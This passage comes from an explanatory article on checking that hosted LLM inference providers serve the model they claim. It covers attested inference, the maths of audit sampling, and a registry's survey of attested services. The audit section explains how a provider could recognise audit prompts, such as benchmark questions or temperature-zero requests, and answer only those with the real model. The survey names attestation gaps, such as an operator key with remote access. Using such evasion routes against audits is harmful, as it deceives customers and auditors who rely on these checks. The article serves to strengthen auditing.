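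*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that splits inference between two servers. It hides the customer's question from each server as long as the two don't cooperate, so a customer would want them at rival companies. The customer checks the result with data that the model's owner publishes. A phone could use Llama 2 70B this way with 179 megabytes of storage instead of 140 gigabytes. The protocol is for published weights, and both hosts would have to run the model.

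### Attested inference

Attestation gives a similar assurance with much less overhead if the measurement covers the weights as well as the software. Modelwrap, from the confidential-computing company Tinfoil, does this with a Merkle tree over the weight files. The operating system checks each block against the tree whenever it reads the block from disk, and refuses to load any block that doesn't match. According to dcolley, the customer compares the tree's root hash in the attestation with the one published for the model. Even slight quantization changes the root hash, so this comparison would reveal a substitution that statistical tests miss.

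The customer needs only the hash. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) explains how an outside auditor can also test a secret model this way. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the tests, and both go into a TEE that releases only the agreed results. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain tried this on eight H200 GPUs with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. Confidential mode slowed ordinary inference by 5 to 7%, but it slowed runs that recorded the model's internal values by 33 to 38%, mainly because the recording tool prevents the software from bundling its commands to the GPU.

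The assurance depends on the security of the hardware. Someone who steals an attestation key through an attack like TEE.fail could attest to any root hash. Trainium and the TPUs that customers can rent today offer no comparable evidence.

### How many requests to check

Apart from attestation and full proofs, these methods rely on samples. Suppose a provider substitutes a fraction *p* of its requests at random, and an audit of one substituted request detects it with probability *q*. Each audit then succeeds with probability *pq*, and the chance that at least one of *n* audits succeeds is

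1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Share of requests substituted | Chance of detection in 50 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.9% | 23 |
| 10% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 5,990 |

Large-scale cheating is easy to catch, while rare faults are not. Misrouting at Bedrock's peak rate of 0.18% would take more than 3,300 audits.

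The formula ignores false alarms. If each audit has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider, 59 audits have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 598 almost certainly will. API-TAIL therefore counts odd answers and sets a limit instead of reacting to the first one. The formula also assumes audits are independent. Anthropic's routing in 2025 was "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so 50 messages in one conversation could amount to little more than one audit.

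The calculation fails if the provider can recognise audits. If it recognises a fraction *r* of them and sends those to the real model, each audit's chance of catching the provider falls to *pq*(1 − *r*). At *p* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.95, 59 audits have a 14% chance of catching it instead of 95%, and at *r* = 1 no number of audits will catch it.

A provider may be able to recognize an audit easily. Cai and colleagues suggest that it could compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that specially constructed queries reveal an audit. Temperature-zero requests are also recognizable, so a provider could use the real model only for them. Moonshot's official prompts are public, so a provider could prepare for those too.

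Auditors can make their requests look ordinary by using real conversations and normal customer accounts, but it is safer to choose which answers to check after the provider has delivered them. If every request has a seed, a checker with the weights can pick delivered answers at random and recompute them with Token-DiFR. The provider can't treat audited requests differently because nobody has selected them when it answers.

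### What a survey of attested services found

Several companies already sell "private" inference on attested machines, mostly with published models. *Is private inference real yet?* is a public registry that requests their attestations every day and checks them automatically. In mid-May 2026 it covered 22 combinations of service and model, and only one, a GLM model at Venice, passed every check the registry required. It still failed a check on the server behind the service, but the registry apparently didn't require that check for this model.

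Not all of the other 21 were insecure. Seven returned errors, such as a timeout or a message that the model didn't exist, and four more, all at Tinfoil, showed no results. A manual review still gave Tinfoil Stage 1, the higher of the registry's two grades, because its operator couldn't change anything that affected users' prompts. But a missing attestation gives a customer no evidence that the provider is running what it claims to run.

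The most serious finding was that some models on RedPill ran on a developer version of the operating system, with a start-up script that gave the operator's key full remote access to the machine. The attestation was genuine and covered this script, but a customer who checked only that the signature was valid would have missed the operator's access. RedPill also resold models from another service, Chutes, whose attestations contained no evidence about the GPU.

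NEAR AI's gateway, the server that passes requests on to the machines running the models, had no list of approved software, so it would accept any Intel TDX machine with current firmware. Hermes, a separate program on the customer's side, made up for this by keeping its own list and comparing the model's name in the attestation with the name the customer had requested. On 5 May, Hermes detected that a live request for DeepSeek-V3.1 had gone to a Qwen model. The registry doesn't record the reason, and the service may have retired the older model without telling its customers.

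The registry uses a verification program from Phala, another company in this market. The program reads the results from NVIDIA's and Intel's attestation services without checking the signatures on them, so someone who can alter those results could turn a failed check into a pass.
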